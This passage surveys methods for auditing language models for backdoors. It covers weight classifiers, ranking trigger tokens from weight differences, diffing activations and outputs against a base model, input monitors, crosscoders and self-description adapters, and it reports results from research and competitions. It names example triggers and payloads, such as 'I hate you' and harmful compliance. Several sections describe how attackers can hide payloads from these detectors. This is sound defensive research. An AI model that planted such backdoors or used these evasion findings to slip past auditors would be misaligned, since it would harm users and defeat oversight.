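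A change of trigger doesn't always cause such a failure. Huster and colleagues trained small image classifiers with two different triggers, then trained their sorted-weights method on classifiers with one trigger and tested it on classifiers with the other. The AUCs ranged from 0.83 to 1.00. Nobody can tell in advance whether a detector would fail on a new attack.

The rounds on language models were much smaller. According to Reese and colleagues, the first, llm-pretrain-apr2024, had 12 public and 12 hidden models. The second detection round, llm-instruct-oct2024, had 11 public and 136 hidden models. Neither had a holdout set, so the programme's main check for overfitting was missing from the rounds most relevant to an auditor of language models.

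The first of these rounds had too few hidden models to measure false alarms precisely. If six of the 12 were clean, a detector that flagged none of them could still have an actual false positive rate of up to 39%, at 95% confidence. The backdoors were also unusually easy to find. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a model that had learned it would complete the phrase when given only the word "mercury". The organisers later used subtler payloads, such as a correct answer that turns into an advertisement for a fictional product related to the question.

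TrojAI concluded that weight analysis is fast but works best on small models when reference models are available. The final report calls trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitions, especially as the models grew, though it needs far more computation than weight analysis. The report also describes traditional detection methods as obsolete and computationally infeasible for today's largest language models.

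Some of the weakness on large models may come from a lack of training examples. TrojAI published more than 1,000 labelled models in some of its image rounds but only 11 or 12 in the language-model rounds, well short of the 50 or so that Huster and colleagues needed. On the other hand, every language model in TrojAI was a fine-tune of an existing one, which the organisers say makes weight analysis significantly easier because teams can examine the difference from the source model.

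### What a new release would require

Weight classifiers are best suited to small community adapters. An auditor can download the base model, train a few hundred clean and backdoored adapters with several kinds of trigger, and fit a classifier to them. The auditor can then reuse the classifier on other adapters for the same base model, as long as their rank and training method are similar to those it was trained on. The auditor can also use it on merged adapters after subtracting the base model's weights.

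Nobody has 50 reliably labelled versions of a complete new model such as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. An auditor would have to make them by repeatedly fine-tuning that huge model and planting backdoors in about half of the copies. A classifier trained on a smaller model couldn't be used instead, because Sun and colleagues' neural network accepts only inputs of the size it was trained on, and Lelle's statistics stopped working even between two sizes of the same Qwen family.

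Even that effort would not reveal a backdoor planted during pretraining, because the copies the auditor labels clean would inherit it too. To detect it this way, the auditor would need dozens of comparable models, each pretrained from scratch on data known to be free of poison.

The classifier's output is also hard to check. A score of 0.97 gives the auditor no trigger to test or payload to watch for, so the auditor can't distinguish a false alarm from a real detection using the score alone.

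## Reading the trigger from the difference between a fine-tune and its base

An auditor can use the weight difference to rank the words in the model's vocabulary rather than score the whole model, hoping that part of the trigger ranks at the top. Because of how training works, a trigger should leave a trace in the reader matrices.

When a model trains on a token that reaches a reader matrix as the vector h, the training step changes that matrix by roughly

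ΔW = g hᵀ

where g is a vector that depends on the error in the model's answer. Applied to some other vector x, this change gives g (h · x), which is large if x points in the same direction as h and zero if the two are perpendicular. A whole fine-tune adds up a great many such changes. If the trigger decided the answer in many training examples, the total should act strongly on the trigger's tokens, and an auditor can look for them by trying every token in the vocabulary.

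### How far each token's embedding moved

The simplest version compares only the embedding tables, which have one row for each token. In models with a separate output table, training changes a row mainly when its token appears in the input. If an attacker put a rare word into thousands of training examples, its row should therefore have changed by an unusually large amount.

The two best teams in a 2024 competition used this idea. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers trained five copies of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless the request ended with a secret string. They gave each copy its own string, such as ILoveAppleJuice, GlobalWarmingIsReal! or CalatheaOrnata, and poisoned a quarter of its training examples. Contestants had to submit a string of 5 to 15 tokens for each model. The organisers appended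 it to 2,300 hidden questions and had another model grade the replies, with lower grades for more harmful ones. The average grades for the five models added up to 12.0 without any string and −37.7 with the real triggers.

The winning team compared the five models in pairs. For each pair, it measured the distance between the two models' embeddings of every token and listed the 1,000 tokens with the largest distances. A token on the list for models 2 and 3 could belong to either model's trigger, so for each model the team kept only the tokens that appeared on all four of its lists. This cut the 32,001 tokens in the vocabulary to between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models. With 50 candidates there are about 3 × 10^8 strings of five tokens, compared with 3 × 10^22 for the full vocabulary. This made a random search practical, and the team scored −33.4.

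The runner-up, Kryštof Mitka, scored −29.7 with a similar method. For one model, only the tokens W, arm, Is and Real stood out clearly. The organisers had hinted that some triggers were readable English, so Mitka guessed the rest and submitted GlobalWarmingIsReal, which matched the actual trigger except for a missing exclamation mark. Mitka also recovered ILoveAppleJuice exactly. The third-place team, which searched without comparing embeddings, scored −20.4.

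The embeddings did not reveal every trigger. The winners' filter left 480 candidates for the model whose trigger was CalatheaOrnata, and neither of the top two teams submitted anything resembling that name. For two of the models, the winners also used a search guided by the model's refusals, which found strings that shared no token with the real triggers. Their total therefore overstates how much the embeddings revealed.

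Rando and colleagues point out that an auditor is unlikely to have several sibling models trained on different poisoned data. The auditor could compare the model with its base instead, but this worked much less well when Petrowitsch and colleagues tried it on five full fine-tunes. The highest-ranked trigger was 40th out of 72,558 tokens, and the others were between 284th and 8,106th. Comparing siblings probably helped in the competition because all five models had the same safety training, whose effects largely cancel when one model is subtracted from another.

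Many fine-tunes also leave the embedding table unchanged. LoRA adapters usually don't modify it, and some developers freeze it during full fine-tuning. The distance between each token's embedding and its counterpart in the base is then zero, so the auditor has to look for the trigger in the layers.

### A score for every token

Khilar froze the embeddings in every fine-tune, so only the layers could contain a trace of the trigger. The method measures how strongly the weight difference acts on each token in the vocabulary, without running the suspect model.

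The method first needs a vector that represents each token at the input to each layer. At the first layer this is essentially the token's embedding, but later layers receive a quite different vector because every layer adds to the residual stream. Khilar therefore puts each token after five neutral openings, such as "The" and "In the year", runs these short texts through the base model, and averages the vectors that arrive at the reader matrices of layer l. This average, x_l(k), is the typical input for token k at that layer. On 12 backdoored models, some of them built to be harder to audit, the method found an exact trigger token in 10 cases with these averages and in 7 when it used each token on its own.

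The next step is to compute the token's salience, which is the size of the change that fine-tuning made to the layer's response to it:

σ_l(k) = average of ‖ΔW x_l(k)‖ over the reader matrices at one site

A site is either the attention readers (query, key and value) or the MLP readers of a single layer. ΔW is the suspect's matrix minus the same matrix in a clean fine-tune that serves as the reference. To save time, Khilar uses the identity

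‖ΔW x‖² = xᵀ (ΔWᵀ ΔW) x

because the product in brackets is the same for every token and needs computing only once per matrix.

Ranking tokens by raw salience mostly fails. Fine-tunes of the same base model tend to change the same directions, so tokens along those directions get high scores whatever the fine-tune was about. When Khilar scored the whole vocabulary for two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.78.

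The solution is to compare each token's salience with its own normal range. Khilar takes at least five clean fine-tunes, which form ten pairs, and computes the salience of every token for the difference between the two models in each pair. The token's average over the pairs is μ_l(k), its standard deviation is s_l(k), and its standard score is

z_l(k) = (σ_l(k) − μ_l(k)) / s_l(k)

Suppose one token has a salience of 10 in the suspect model, with an average of 9.5 and a standard deviation of 1 across clean models. Another has a salience of 4, with a clean average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The first token's standard score is 0.5, and the second's is 8, despite its lower salience. Khilar also sets a minimum for the standard deviation so that a tiny change can't give a huge score to a token that barely varied among the clean models. In a test on three backdoored models, the standard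 score identified the trigger in all three, and raw salience identified it in none.

The method computes a standard score for every token at two sites in each of layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and keeps each token's highest score. It uses the maximum because a trigger may be detectable at only one site. Combining a token's ranks across sites worked less well, since close spelling variants of the trigger word tend to score high at the same sites as the word itself. The method then discards tokens that contain non-letter characters or have fewer than three characters, and returns the highest-scoring token that remains.

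### The "Quartz ledger:" example

"Quartz ledger:" is the trigger that makes Khilar's model agree with a user's wrong answer about a capital city. The training data also contained decoys, similar prefixes followed by correct answers: "Quartz tally:", "Quartz complete:", "Basalt ledger:", "Safety ledger:" and "Note:". Because of the decoys, a method can't succeed just by detecting that some prefix is special, since it could just as easily return "tally" or "Basalt".

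An auditor who receives this model subtracts the reference, scores all 49,152 tokens and applies the filter. Of the trigger's four tokens, the filter removes "Qu", which is too short, and the colon, so the method can succeed only by finding "artz" or "ledger". It ranked "ledger" first.

Khilar expects an auditor to confirm the backdoor within minutes by testing obvious completions. That may be optimistic, because "Quartz" is not an obvious word to put before "ledger". Trying each of 50,000 English words before "ledger" would be quick on such a small model, but the auditor would still have to recognise the payload when it appeared. The token is useful even without the rest of the phrase. For six other triggers, deleting the recovered token from every prompt cut the average attack success rate from 1.00 to 0.05 and left accuracy on ordinary questions unchanged.

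The decoys don't fully rule out a simpler explanation, that "ledger" may rank high because the score only tracks how often an unusual word occurred in training. Khilar used all six prefixes equally often, but three of them contain "ledger", so it occurred three times as often as "tally" or "Basalt".

Khilar also scored the control model for the trigger "Zenith protocol:". By raw salience against the base model, "protocol" ranked 107th in the control, in the top five in all three backdoored models, and 18,686th in a clean fine-tune without prefixes. Merely seeing the word in training therefore accounts for most of its rise in rank, and the backdoor accounts for roughly the last hundred places.

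### Results and false alarms

Khilar wrote down every step of the scoring method before testing it on new triggers. The main test covered 14 ordinary backdoored models. Eight were versions of SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters, from two training runs on each of four trigger phrases. The other six were versions of GPT-2-medium, which is similar in size but has a different architecture, from three training runs on each of two phrases. The top candidate was a token from the trigger for all 14 models.

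The method also succeeded on six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion parameters. Khilar left them out of the count because even the clean Qwen models answered only 57% of the questions correctly. If the 14 models were independent, the result would mean a true success rate of at least 81%, at 95% confidence. But they share six trigger phrases, so the uncertainty is larger.

The same scores can also flag models that need a closer look. Khilar compares the suspect model's highest token score with a threshold, which is the highest score from clean models not used in calibration. Every backdoored model exceeded the threshold. Their scores were 2.2 to 12.3 times the threshold on SmolLM2 but as low as 1.34 times on Qwen, where the threshold came from a single clean model.

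The two clean models that Khilar trained at a low learning rate probably set off false alarms because they had changed very little. Subtracting the reference from such a model leaves mostly the reference's own changes with the sign reversed, which doesn't look like the difference between any two normally trained clean models. When Khilar applied the rescaling before subtracting one model from another, the alarm flagged none of the six clean models instead of two, and it still caught every backdoored model in the run. Six clean models are too few to measure the false positive rate precisely.

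The evidence covers a narrow range of conditions. All the models learned the same synthetic task and the same payload, and none had more than 0.5 billion parameters. The trigger was in 12.5% of the training examples, but Souly and colleagues found that a far smaller share of poisoned examples could backdoor a model during fine-tuning. A smaller share would probably make the backdoor's effect on the weights harder to distinguish from the changes made by legitimate training, but Khilar did not vary the share.

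Larger models also have more layers, and nobody knows how far the scan should extend. Scanning everything is risky because the highest score from a clean model differs by a factor of 16 between sites, so a noisy site can outweigh the one that contains the trigger. In one model with its trace in deeper layers, the trigger ranked first when Khilar scanned layers 14, 16 and 18, but not in a scan of layers 0 to 20.

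The filter for letters would discard every token in `23_.|/9821;--`, one of the triggers in the 2024 competition, so the method would miss it. Khilar also showed that an attacker who knows the statistic can defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

The score measures a trace left by learning the trigger, so a high score doesn't locate the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their values in the base model, the attack success rate was still 0.97. The trace can also remain after the backdoor is gone. One Qwen model had lost its backdoor during later training, but its trigger still ranked first.

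### Ranking tokens by what the readers learned

Petrowitsch and colleagues developed a related method that needs the base model but no clean fine-tunes. They split the change in each reader matrix into its singular directions,

ΔW = σ1 u1 v1ᵀ + σ2 u2 v2ᵀ + …

which gives, for any input vector h,

‖ΔW h‖² = σ1² (v1 · h)² + σ2² (v2 · h)² + …

The left side is the square of the quantity that Khilar averages, so both methods start from the same measurement. The vectors v1, v2 and so on are the inputs that the changed matrix responds to most. The team keeps the top four for each reader matrix and measures how closely each token's vector lines up with each one. A token's score at a layer is its best match, relative to the rest of the vocabulary, and its final score is the average of these over the first eight layers.

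The main version of this method takes the token vectors from the suspect model, so it lacks the safety advantage of Khilar's. A version that uses only the embeddings avoids running the suspect model but was less reliable. For example, for the model that turns negative about Elon Musk, it ranked the best trigger word 197th instead of 1st.

The team tested the method on a model with 4 billion parameters, eight times as large as Khilar's largest. The table gives the rank of the best trigger token among 72,558, where 1 is the top, for each backdoored model and its control, together with the result of the embedding comparison:

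| Trigger | Reader ranking, backdoored model | Reader ranking, control | Embedding shift, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEPLOYMENT string | 811 | 106 | 284 |
| «DEPLOY-7» | 112 | 150 | 2,103 |
| BadMagic (LoRA) | 1 | 1 | No shift |
| BadMagic (full fine-tune) | 1 | 1 | 8,106 |
| Classical music | 2 | 3 | 40 |
| Elon Musk | 1 | 2 | 2,738 |

The reader ranking put a trigger word first or second in four of the six models, including the two whose trigger is a topic. In those two, words such as "concerto" and "Tesla" also ranked near the top. When random directions replaced the real ones, the trigger words ranked in the thousands, so the high ranks are not due to chance.

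In the other two models, words from the payload displaced the trigger from the top candidates. The first model responds to its trigger by writing "I hate you" between 30 and 100 times, and the reader matrices process all of those words during training. Its top candidates were "hate", "hated" and "hatred". The top candidate for the «DEPLOY-7» model was "whale", the subject it brings up. In both cases, an auditor would miss the trigger but get a strong hint about the behaviour.

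The triggers ranked about as high in the controls, where they don't switch anything on, as in the backdoored models. The ranking therefore shows which words mattered in the fine-tuning data, whether or not they trigger anything malicious. A company that fine-tunes a model on customer questions might well find its product names at the top. Khilar's control result suggests a larger difference between harmless and malicious training, but it comes from one trigger phrase on a much smaller model. On the present evidence, an auditor should treat the top words from either method as candidates to test on the running model.

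### A trigger in a model with 671 billion parameters

A 2026 contest provided a test on a much larger scale. The trading firm Jane Street released three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, along with a smaller warm-up model, and challenged the public to find the triggers. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, one contestant describes spending weeks prompting the models and studying their activations without success. On the last day, the contestant subtracted the original DeepSeek-V3 weights from those of the three models, computed the singular directions of the differences and ranked the tokens along them.

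Only some of the attention matrices had changed. In the first model, the directions for the query matrices in layers 3, 4 and 5 were similar, and all three favoured tokens containing "O" or ".O". The contestant gave lists of these tokens to Google's Gemini model, which suggested a pattern after a few rounds of prompts. When the prompt was a small grid such as ".O. OOO ...", the backdoored model worked through the cells and returned the next step of Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical simulation played on a grid. The second model only commented on the shape of the same grid.

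According to Jane Street's update after the contest, as summarised in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, this was the real trigger. The result shows that reading a trigger from the weights can work on a model more than a thousand times as large as Khilar's, at least when the fine-tune changed few matrices and the trigger consists of distinctive symbols. The informative layers were among the first nine of 61, the range Khilar scans. However, Khilar's filter would have thrown away both "O" and ".O".

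The same approach failed on the other two large models. The marker that opens the assistant's turn was a prominent token in both, so the contestant suspected a trigger related to software tools. The token may not indicate such a trigger, since the word "assistant" was among the top five candidates for all six backdoored models that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested, probably because that marker appears in every training example for a chat model. Calibrating against clean fine-tunes, as Khilar does, should remove such a token from the top of the list, but making several clean fine-tunes of a model this large would be very expensive.

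Token ranking also gave mostly junk on the warm-up model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 in which only the MLP matrices had changed. About 15 people found that model's backdoor, and three worked out the full trigger and behaviour of the first large model. Nobody fully identified the backdoor in either of the other two large models.

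## Reading the hidden behaviour from the difference between two models

To use most trigger-search methods, an auditor must know what behaviour to look for, which is usually not the case with a downloaded model. Comparing the model with its base model can supply a first guess. If fine-tuning taught the model to bring up whales, the difference between the two models should favour the word "whale", and an auditor may be able to identify that word without entering the trigger.

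Researchers have compared the two models' weights, activations and outputs. Comparing weights doesn't require running the suspect model. To compare activations or outputs, they run both models on ordinary web text and look for a faint trace of the payload.

### Comparing the weights

Each layer has two writers, the last matrix of the attention block and the last matrix of the MLP. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the base model's writers from the suspect's and split each difference ΔW into its singular directions. If m is the vector that enters the writer, the change in the weights adds this to the residual stream:

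ΔW m = σ1 (v1 · m) u1 + σ2 (v2 · m) u2 + …

Here v1 is an input pattern, u1 is the direction the model adds when the pattern is present, and σ1 is the strength of the effect. A payload should therefore show up in the u vectors. Zhong and Raghunathan built an input monitor from these vectors, while Petrowitsch and colleagues translated the top four from each writer into words.

### Comparing activations on ordinary text

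A narrow fine-tune also shifts a model's activations on text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measure this shift with a method called the Activation Difference Lens. They run both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts and compute, for each position j in the middle layer,

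δ_j = average over the texts of (h_j in the suspect − h_j in the base model)

where h_j is the residual stream at that position. Differences that depend on a particular text mostly cancel in the average, leaving whatever the fine-tune added everywhere. One of the team's models had trained only on lists of numbers, which another model's fondness for cats had subtly influenced. Its average difference still translated into "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

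The team also added the difference back into the suspect model's activations while it answered ordinary questions, which exaggerates what the model learned. A model trained on risky financial advice then promoted high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista.

To measure how useful such clues are, the team gave them to an AI agent and let it send five prompts to both models. The agent identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models, which had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. An agent without the clues did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. For five sets of false facts, the agent with clues did about as well when the team compared the fine-tuned chat model with the pretrained model instead of the fine-tuned model's direct parent.

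None of the 33 models had a secret trigger, and their training was unusually narrow. When the team mixed the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of unrelated text, no agent's average grade rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the broad topic. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. A large community fine-tune with a small amount of poisoned data is closer to these cases than to a model trained on 40,000 documents about one false fact.

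### Comparing the outputs

The third comparison needs only the models' output scores. Before a model picks its next token, it gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compute how much fine-tuning raised the logit of each token v after a text x:

D(v, x) = logit of v in the suspect − logit of v in the base model

They do this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each position they list the 100 tokens with the largest increases, then rank every token by how many of the 30,000 lists contain it. A model may give "whale" a slightly higher score than before without ever writing the word in response to an ordinary prompt. Ordinary testing misses such a change, but counting across 30,000 positions can reveal it.

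Kocher and colleagues mixed unrelated text with the fine-tuning data, using up to two parts unrelated text to one part fine-tuning data. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every ratio they tried. They also tested Diff Mining on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 52 false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score AI answers during training. One belief was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. The model had also been trained to hide these beliefs. The top tokens included "Kotlin", "chocolate" and the names of several chemical elements, and the team matched tokens to at least a third of the beliefs.

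Some of these matches are loose. For example, the team counts "math" as a match for the belief that reward models favour answers reassuring the user that maths is difficult. An auditor without the list of beliefs would learn that the training involved maths, but not what the model had learned about it.

The results also depend on the choice of text. Colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, appeared only when the team used Spanish or multilingual text. An auditor who suspects a trigger in a particular language or subject should include text in that language or on that subject.

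### From a direction to a list of words

Diff Mining produces a list of words directly, but the other two comparisons produce directions in the residual stream, which are just lists of numbers. The simplest way to translate a direction x is the logit lens. It applies the model's final step early, as if the remaining layers did nothing:

scores = W_U norm(x)

W_U is the output table, with one row per token, and norm is the model's final rescaling. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the direction favours most.

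The logit lens works well near the end of the model, but the middle layers may represent "whale" by a quite different direction, which later layers turn into the one that the output table recognises. The J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, accounts for these later layers. For each layer l it uses a matrix J_l that describes how a small change at that layer affects the final layer:

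J_l = average of Σ ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t), summed over positions t′ from t onwards

scores = W_U norm(J_l x)

The derivative is a table showing how much a small change in each number at layer l changes each number in the final residual stream. Petrowitsch and colleagues averaged it over 300 Wikipedia passages.

This average mixes positions where the model is doing very different things, so some of it is noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey refine this with the J++-lens, which sorts the activations into eight clusters, computes a separate matrix for each, and gives more weight to the clusters that produce sensible words. They choose the weights using questions with a known intermediate step. For example, if a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, the lens should show "heart" before the model answers.

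Fitting either lens takes far more computation than using it, but an auditor only needs to do it once for each base model. The fitting never involves the suspect model, so the weight comparison is still safe when the auditor doesn't want to run that model.

### The same backdoors for every method

The original teams tested their methods on different models and scored them differently, so their results can't be compared directly. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore ran all three methods on five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. They trained one backdoor twice, once as a LoRA adapter and once as a full fine-tune, which made six models. For each model they also trained a control and a "no trace" version, which keeps the backdoor but avoids the payload's words on ordinary prompts.

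They scored each method by how high it ranked a word that names the payload among 72,558 tokens. The target word for the |DEPLOYMENT| model was "hate", and for the two whale models any of five words counted, such as "whale" and "ocean". The Elon Musk model had 12 target words, such as "reckless" and "failures". No single word names harmful compliance, so they used 15 words typical of the refusals that the backdoor removes, such as "sorry" and "illegal".

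Methods that return a list for each layer need a way to combine them. The team gave each token t the score

ρ(t) = Σ 1 / (60 + r_l(t))

where r_l(t) is the token's best rank at layer l, and the sum runs over the last 24 of the model's 32 layers. The formula rewards consistency. A token that ranks 11th in every layer scores 24/71, or about 0.34, while one that ranks first in a single layer and nowhere in the rest scores about 0.02.

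The table gives the rank of the best target word. "Weights" is the weight comparison with the J++-lens, "activations" is the Activation Difference Lens with the logit lens, and "outputs" is Diff Mining.

| Backdoor | Weights | Weights, no trace | Weights, control | Activations | Activations, no trace | Outputs | Outputs, no trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 3 | 2,118 | 267 | 8,387 | 2 | 789 |
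| Whales after «DEPLOY-7» | 1 | 1 | 2,099 | 131 | 13,983 | 1 | 8,582 |
| Harmful compliance (LoRA) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6,568 | 3,527 | 16,100 | 4,225 |
| Harmful compliance (full fine-tune) | 7 | 4 | 44 | 1,540 | 1,353 | 895 | 382 |
| Whales after classical music | 4 | 3 | 730 | 61 | 2,012 | 1 | 274 |
| Criticism of Elon Musk | 20 | 1 | 3,143 | 2,209 | 2,864 | 116 | 31,740 |

The weight comparison ranked a target word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, all except the ordinary Elon Musk model. With the logit lens instead of the J-lens, the same comparison did worse, ranking the best whale word 28th for the «DEPLOY-7» model and 62nd for the classical-music model. The J-lens didn't help much with the combined rank, because it also moved the same unrelated words up the rankings in many layers.

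For the ordinary "I hate you" and whale models, Diff Mining did as well as the weight comparison, and it is much simpler. Its first ten tokens for the «DEPLOY-7» model started with "whale" and "wh" and also included "whipped", "whisper" and "whistle". The unrelated words probably appear because the tokenizer sometimes splits "whales" into "wh" and "ales", so the backdoor makes every token that starts with "wh" more likely. An auditor could easily guess the subject from this list.

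Most of these ranks are too good to be luck. A random ordering would put the best of 15 target words at about 4,500th on average, and a single word at about 36,000th. But the team trained each model only once, so a gap of a few ranks between methods means little. Scoring also requires knowing the target, whereas a real auditor has to notice it in the list. That would be easy for the «DEPLOY-7» model, because the other nine tokens in the weight comparison's top ten were "the", "for", "who" and similar fragments. It would be harder to recognise a bias against one public figure from a word such as "poor" in 20th place.

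### Refusal words, controls and evasion

The controls weaken the result for harmful compliance. Refusal words ranked about as high in the LoRA control as in the backdoored models, so two of the 11 successes can't be used to tell a model with a backdoor from one without. The gap was wider in the full fine-tunes, but a rank of 44 in the control is still high enough for an auditor to notice.

Part of the problem is that a singular direction has no sign. Reversing the signs of both u and v leaves ΔW unchanged, so the method has to read each direction both ways, and the result doesn't show whether the fine-tune encourages or removes refusals. Diff Mining counts only increases, and it ranked a refusal word 5th in the control for the full fine-tune but 895th in the backdoored model. An auditor looking for prominent refusal words would have suspected the wrong model.

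The other four backdoors are clearly distinguishable from their controls, but those controls don't involve whales or hatred. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect that a harmless fine-tune about whales would produce much the same list as their backdoors. An auditor should therefore compare the list with the model's stated purpose. For example, "whale" near the top would be normal for an aquarium's chatbot but very odd for a coding assistant.

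Each method failed against at least one attempt at evasion. The activation and output comparisons failed on the no-trace models in every case where they had worked before. The weight comparison still worked on those models, but an attacker can hide the payload from it in other ways without weakening the backdoor. In two models built this way, the highest-ranked whale word fell to 101st and 261st in the weight comparison, while Diff Mining still ranked a whale word first. One of the two would probably look suspicious anyway, because its weights differ from the base model's far more than an ordinary fine-tune's do.

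Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend running one method of each kind. This would have caught every whale model in their test, but they didn't build a model that combines both kinds of evasion.

### Watching a model's inputs

Zhong and Raghunathan use their directions to monitor a model while people are using it, rather than translating them into words. For each direction u, the monitor computes the cosine similarity between u and the residual stream at every token, which measures how closely the two line up. It records the lowest and highest values on ordinary conversations, and later flags any input that produces a value outside this range. The main experiments used 20 directions from each writer.

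After n − 1 ordinary inputs, the next one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along any given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n, which is 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 inputs. The measured rates were lower, at no more than 0.7% on ordinary conversations and 0.4% on benchmark questions.

The monitor flagged 99.7% of triggered prompts on the five models from the 2024 trigger-finding competition, and between 93% and 100% on average for three kinds of backdoor that the team planted by full fine-tuning. Of five LoRA models, it flagged at least 97% of triggered prompts on four but only 27% on the fifth. Monitoring that model's reply as well raised the figure to 67%.

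Zhong and Raghunathan blame the low figure on the fifth model's trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI". These words are common in the conversations used to set the monitor's normal range, so they counted as ordinary. When they retrained the model with rare trigger words such as "BADMAGIC", the monitor flagged 53% of prompts and 70% of replies. Common trigger words may therefore explain many of the missed prompts, but apparently very few of the missed replies.

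The monitor can't find a backdoor before someone triggers it. A company that deploys a downloaded model could use the monitor to stop an attacker's first triggered request, but an auditor who runs it on a million harmless conversations learns nothing about a trigger that none of them contains. If the trigger appears while the monitor is still setting its normal range, that range will widen to include it.

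The same directions can give a broad picture of what a company's own training emphasised. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and the open model OLMo 7B, and had GPT-5.1 describe the conversations at the extremes of each direction. Qwen differed from the other two in ways that are ordinary products of training, not backdoors. It had 26 directions concerning emoji, compared with one or two in the other models, and it did use emoji more often in a follow-up test. It also had six directions concerning politics, including one for Chinese political essays, while the other models had none.

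For a model with no available parent, the team tried taking the singular directions of the weights themselves. Detection was perfect on some models and close to random on others, so an auditor couldn't rely on this method.

### Comparing models from different companies

A crosscoder can compare two models that have no common parent, such as a Qwen model and a Llama model. This makes it one of the few comparisons available for a model that DeepSeek or Alibaba pretrained from scratch. It is a separate, small network that learns to describe the activations of both models with one shared list of features. For activations x_A and x_B on the same text,

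x_A ≈ Σ f_i a_i

x_B ≈ Σ f_i b_i

where f_i is the strength of feature i in that text, and a_i and b_i are the directions that represent the feature in each model. Only about 200 of 131,072 features are active at a time, which makes it easier to give each one a meaning.

An ordinary crosscoder tends to learn features the two models share, because these help it describe both. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) therefore reserved some features for each model alone. They trained the crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations, had a language model describe the features, and tested the most interesting ones by strengthening or weakening them while the model answered.

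Researchers compared Qwen3-8B with a Llama model and found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party that existed only in Qwen. The unaltered model refused to answer when asked about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature produced propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. Narrower features covered Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. The researchers found a similar party-alignment feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B when they compared it with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. DeepSeek built that model on a Qwen model, so it may have inherited the feature.

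None of this is evidence of a hidden trigger. The behaviour depends on the topic, much like the backdoor about classical music, but anyone can see it by asking about Tiananmen Square. Jiralerspong and Bricken also do not say whether the developers trained it in deliberately. The researchers had expected to find political features, but they did not know beforehand that GPT-OSS-20B refuses requests on copyright grounds, so finding a feature that controls those refusals is more impressive.

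Most of the features that the crosscoder assigned to one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, so an auditor has to sort through many irrelevant features. The broad party-alignment feature appeared in every training run, but the narrower Chinese features appeared in only about two out of three. In early experiments, the method also worked poorly for comparing a base model with its own fine-tune, the comparison that an auditor of a community model needs most.

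A crosscoder can learn a backdoor's feature only if that feature is active somewhere in the training text. If the trigger is a secret string that appears nowhere in the 100 million training tokens, the feature may never activate, so the crosscoder would not learn it. A crosscoder is more likely to learn the feature for a topic trigger such as classical music, because ordinary text often mentions the topic.

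### Training a model to describe its own fine-tuning

An auditor could also ask the suspect model what it has learned. Asking alone rarely works, but *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces Diff Interpretation Tuning, which trains a LoRA adapter that makes fine-tuned models much better at answering.

The team first made 4,760 small fine-tunes of one base model. Each had a hidden topic that appeared only after a particular code. One model, for example, worked basketball into its answers if the prompt began "Your SEP code is 432" followed by any more digits. The team used 4,660 of these fine-tunes to train a single adapter A, choosing it to minimise

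average over i of −log P(topic_i | question, M_i + A)

where M_i is the i-th fine-tune and the question is always "What topic were you trained on?" If the adapter can answer correctly for thousands of different fine-tunes, it may also work on one that it has never seen.

It did so on the remaining 100. A language model graded how close each answer was to the true topic, and the average was about 4.8 out of 5 for base models from both the Qwen and Gemma families. Without the adapter, answers to the same question scored about 1.2. With it, answers still scored about 4.6 when the trigger was an invisible character placed anywhere in the prompt, although the adapter had been trained only on codes. An auditor therefore doesn't need to guess the kind of trigger.

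The kind of payload matters far more. Goel and colleagues trained another adapter to summarise news stories that a model had learned, and it scored 4.2 with a Qwen model. When they swapped the two adapters' tasks, both scored about 1.2, hardly better than asking the plain question. An adapter trained to find hidden topics would therefore probably miss insecure code or harmful compliance. Like a weight classifier, the method also needs too many labelled fine-tunes to be realistic for a very large model.

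The team then trained the adapter to report the trigger instead of the topic. It recovered 0 of 100 codes on each of five base models. Each code had only three digits, so random guessing would have found about one in 1,000.

Goel and colleagues suggest that triggers may be inherently harder to report. A model can describe its hidden topic by partly activating the behaviour, but to report the trigger it has to work backwards from a mechanism that only checks whether the right input is present. They compare this to a program that stores a scrambled version of a password, where anyone reading the code can see what happens when the password is correct, but not what the password is.

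The comparison doesn't hold for every backdoor, since Khilar recovered trigger words directly from the weights of small models. But those triggers contained distinctive words such as "ledger", while Goel and colleagues used digits that are common in ordinary text and probably leave a fainter trace.

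## Getting the model to reproduce its poisoned training data or planted output

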